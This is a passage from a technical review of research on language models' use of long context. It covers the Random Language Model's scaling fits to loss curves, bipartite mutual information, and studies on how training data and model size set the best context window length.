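*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) develops a richer version of the shared-variable idea. The Random Language Model, introduced earlier for its phase transitions, generates text from a random grammar. De Giuli gives each document its own variant of the grammar, in which every rule has a switch with two settings. A reader does not know the settings in advance and learns one bit the first time the document uses each rule.

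New rules turn up ever more rarely. After K tokens, the number of different rules seen grows roughly as K^a, with a below 1. The chance that the next token reveals a new one shrinks as K^(a−1), and so does the excess loss from not knowing the document's grammar. De Giuli read the points off Scheibner and colleagues' published curves and fitted this formula to them:

| Model | Text | Fitted a | Shrinkage of excess loss from K = 100 to K = 10,000, by the power law |
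|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | C4 | 0.36 | 19-fold |
| Llama 3.2 | C4 | 0.29 | 26-fold |
| Qwen3 | C4 | 0.25 | 32-fold |
| Scheibner and colleagues' own | C4 | 0.21 | 37-fold |
| OLMo 2 | Poetry | 0.33 | 22-fold |
| OLMo 2 | Wikipedia | 0.09 | 66-fold |

The fits are very good over much of the range, but they have three adjustable parameters, and De Giuli tuned some of them by hand. The exponent a should be a property of the text, yet it varies from 0.21 to 0.36 between models given the same corpus. The fitted number of hidden symbols is between 53 and 139, far below the 10,000 or so that De Giuli infers from word frequencies. He can remove this mismatch by assuming that each new rule provides much less than one bit of information.

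The formula also levels off at 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character on C4. But for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the measured code length keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the fitted curves are nearly flat. The fits therefore do not establish whether English has a positive entropy rate.

De Giuli's account covers a trained model reading a document and does not include training, but it does explain how distant text can keep improving predictions without a particular distance at which it starts to help. The same document-level settings affect near and distant tokens, so correlations between them can fade very slowly while the benefit of each extra token becomes tiny.

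### What pairs of tokens leave out

Pairwise correlations may be a poor guide to where distant text is useful, since they can be strong where it is of little use. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) support this with two examples in *L²M*. In the first, all the tokens in a sequence are identical. With a vocabulary of 8,192, any token reveals 13 bits about any other, however far away, but the previous token is enough to predict the next one. The second example compares two families of artificial sequences whose pairwise correlations fall with distance in the same way. In one, the information shared by the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of the sequence's length, while in the other it grows only logarithmically.

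Chen and colleagues propose measuring bipartite mutual information, which is the information shared between the two halves of a passage. They estimate it from how much better a model predicts the second half after reading the first. Using Llama 3.1 405B on Wikipedia and on books published before 1919, they found that bipartite mutual information grows as a power law with passage length over thousands of tokens. In the same texts, the mutual information between pairs of individual tokens declined with the distance between them.

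Earlier estimates of the growth exponent vary widely. Wilfried Hilberg obtained about 0.5 in 1990 from passages of at most 100 characters, and a later study using compression programs found 0.95 over millions of tokens. Chen and colleagues think 0.95 is probably too high because imperfect compression inflates it. They also think their own method probably underestimates the exponent.

This law is closely related to the conditional entropies in the horizon theory, because the entropy of a passage is the sum of the conditional entropies of its tokens. If H_n approaches the entropy rate as n^(−γ), with γ below 1, the information shared by two halves of a passage of length L grows as L^(1−γ). With γ = 0.325 from TinyStories, doubling the passage length increases the shared information by 60 per cent. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues therefore includes multi-token structure in the benefit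 from context, through γ. It relies on token pairs only when predicting how much text a model needs to obtain that benefit, and the two examples call this step into question.

Under this law, a model must also store enough about the first half to predict the second. Chen and colleagues prove that the size of this memory limits how much shared information a model can capture. A transformer's memory grows with every token it reads, while a Mamba model of a given size has a fixed memory. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds on 4,096-token passages from books. A GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well early in the passage, but GPT-2 did better later on. A larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, did worse early on than a Mamba model with 790 million but caught up later. Weak use of distant context can therefore come from limited memory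 as well as from too little text. However, none of these experiments varied the amount of training data.

### How long a window can a given amount of text support?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, varied both the amount of training data and the length of the context window. They trained six-layer GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens of long web documents and tested them on another 134 million tokens. At each dataset size, validation loss fell and then rose as the window grew. The window with the lowest loss was longer for models trained on more text.

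Their explanation is that a longer window lowers the conditional entropy, which is the best possible loss, but makes prediction harder to learn, so the model's loss ends up further above that minimum. Suppose that doubling the window lowers the minimum by 0.02 bits. If the gap grows by 0.03 bits with 200 million training tokens and by 0.01 bits with 750 million, the longer window raises the model's loss by 0.01 bits with the smaller dataset and lowers it by 0.01 bits with the larger one.

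Shi and colleagues found a different best window at each dataset size, which gives a rough check on the bunched thresholds. Over this 3.75-fold range of data, the horizon would grow about 2.1-fold with the TinyStories exponent and about 60,000-fold with β = 0.06. In the second case, the best window should have jumped from very short to the longest available. It didn't, so being able to detect a distant correlation between two tokens is evidently not enough to make a longer window worthwhile.

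But the best window depends on both the prediction horizon and how much harm the extra tokens do. It could change smoothly whether the model learned to use each lag abruptly or gradually. The number of training steps also rose with dataset size, from about 2,000 to 7,500, so some of the change in the best window could be due to longer training.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial task where the answer depends on whether two particular bits match. Neither bit alone is correlated with the answer, so pairwise correlations could not have determined the best context length. On small datasets, networks with long contexts sometimes did no better than guessing.

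*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) kept the amount of training text fixed and varied the context window over a wider range, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens from books of at least 65,536 tokens each. Each model trained for 9,537 steps of about a million tokens.

Lengthening the window improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, at all four model sizes. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at windows of around 2,048 tokens, and the loss on other texts was lowest at around 8,192. In a control experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the sequences equally long but removed the long-range context, and both the gain and the decline disappeared.

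Their explanation is that a model with plenty of relevant text in its window has less need to store the same information in its parameters. In support, they found that longer windows shifted training updates towards attention and away from the feed-forward layers, which researchers often link to stored knowledge. Uzunoglu and colleagues consider this explanation complementary to that of Shi and colleagues, in which long context is harder to learn from.

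These tests used short inputs, so the decline does not show that models failed to use distant tokens. Lack of practice at predicting from short contexts might also contribute. With 512-token training windows, about 2 billion of the 10 billion training predictions have fewer than 100 tokens of context, compared with about 30 million with 32,768-token windows. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found evidence that the best training window depends partly on the length of the test inputs.

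Training on longer sequences can improve a model's performance on long inputs. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes continued training of an existing model. Switching from training sequences of 64,000 tokens to sequences of 512,000 at first lowered the model's performance on 64,000-token inputs. After 4 billion more tokens of training, it did better on inputs of that length than a model that had stayed with the shorter training sequences.
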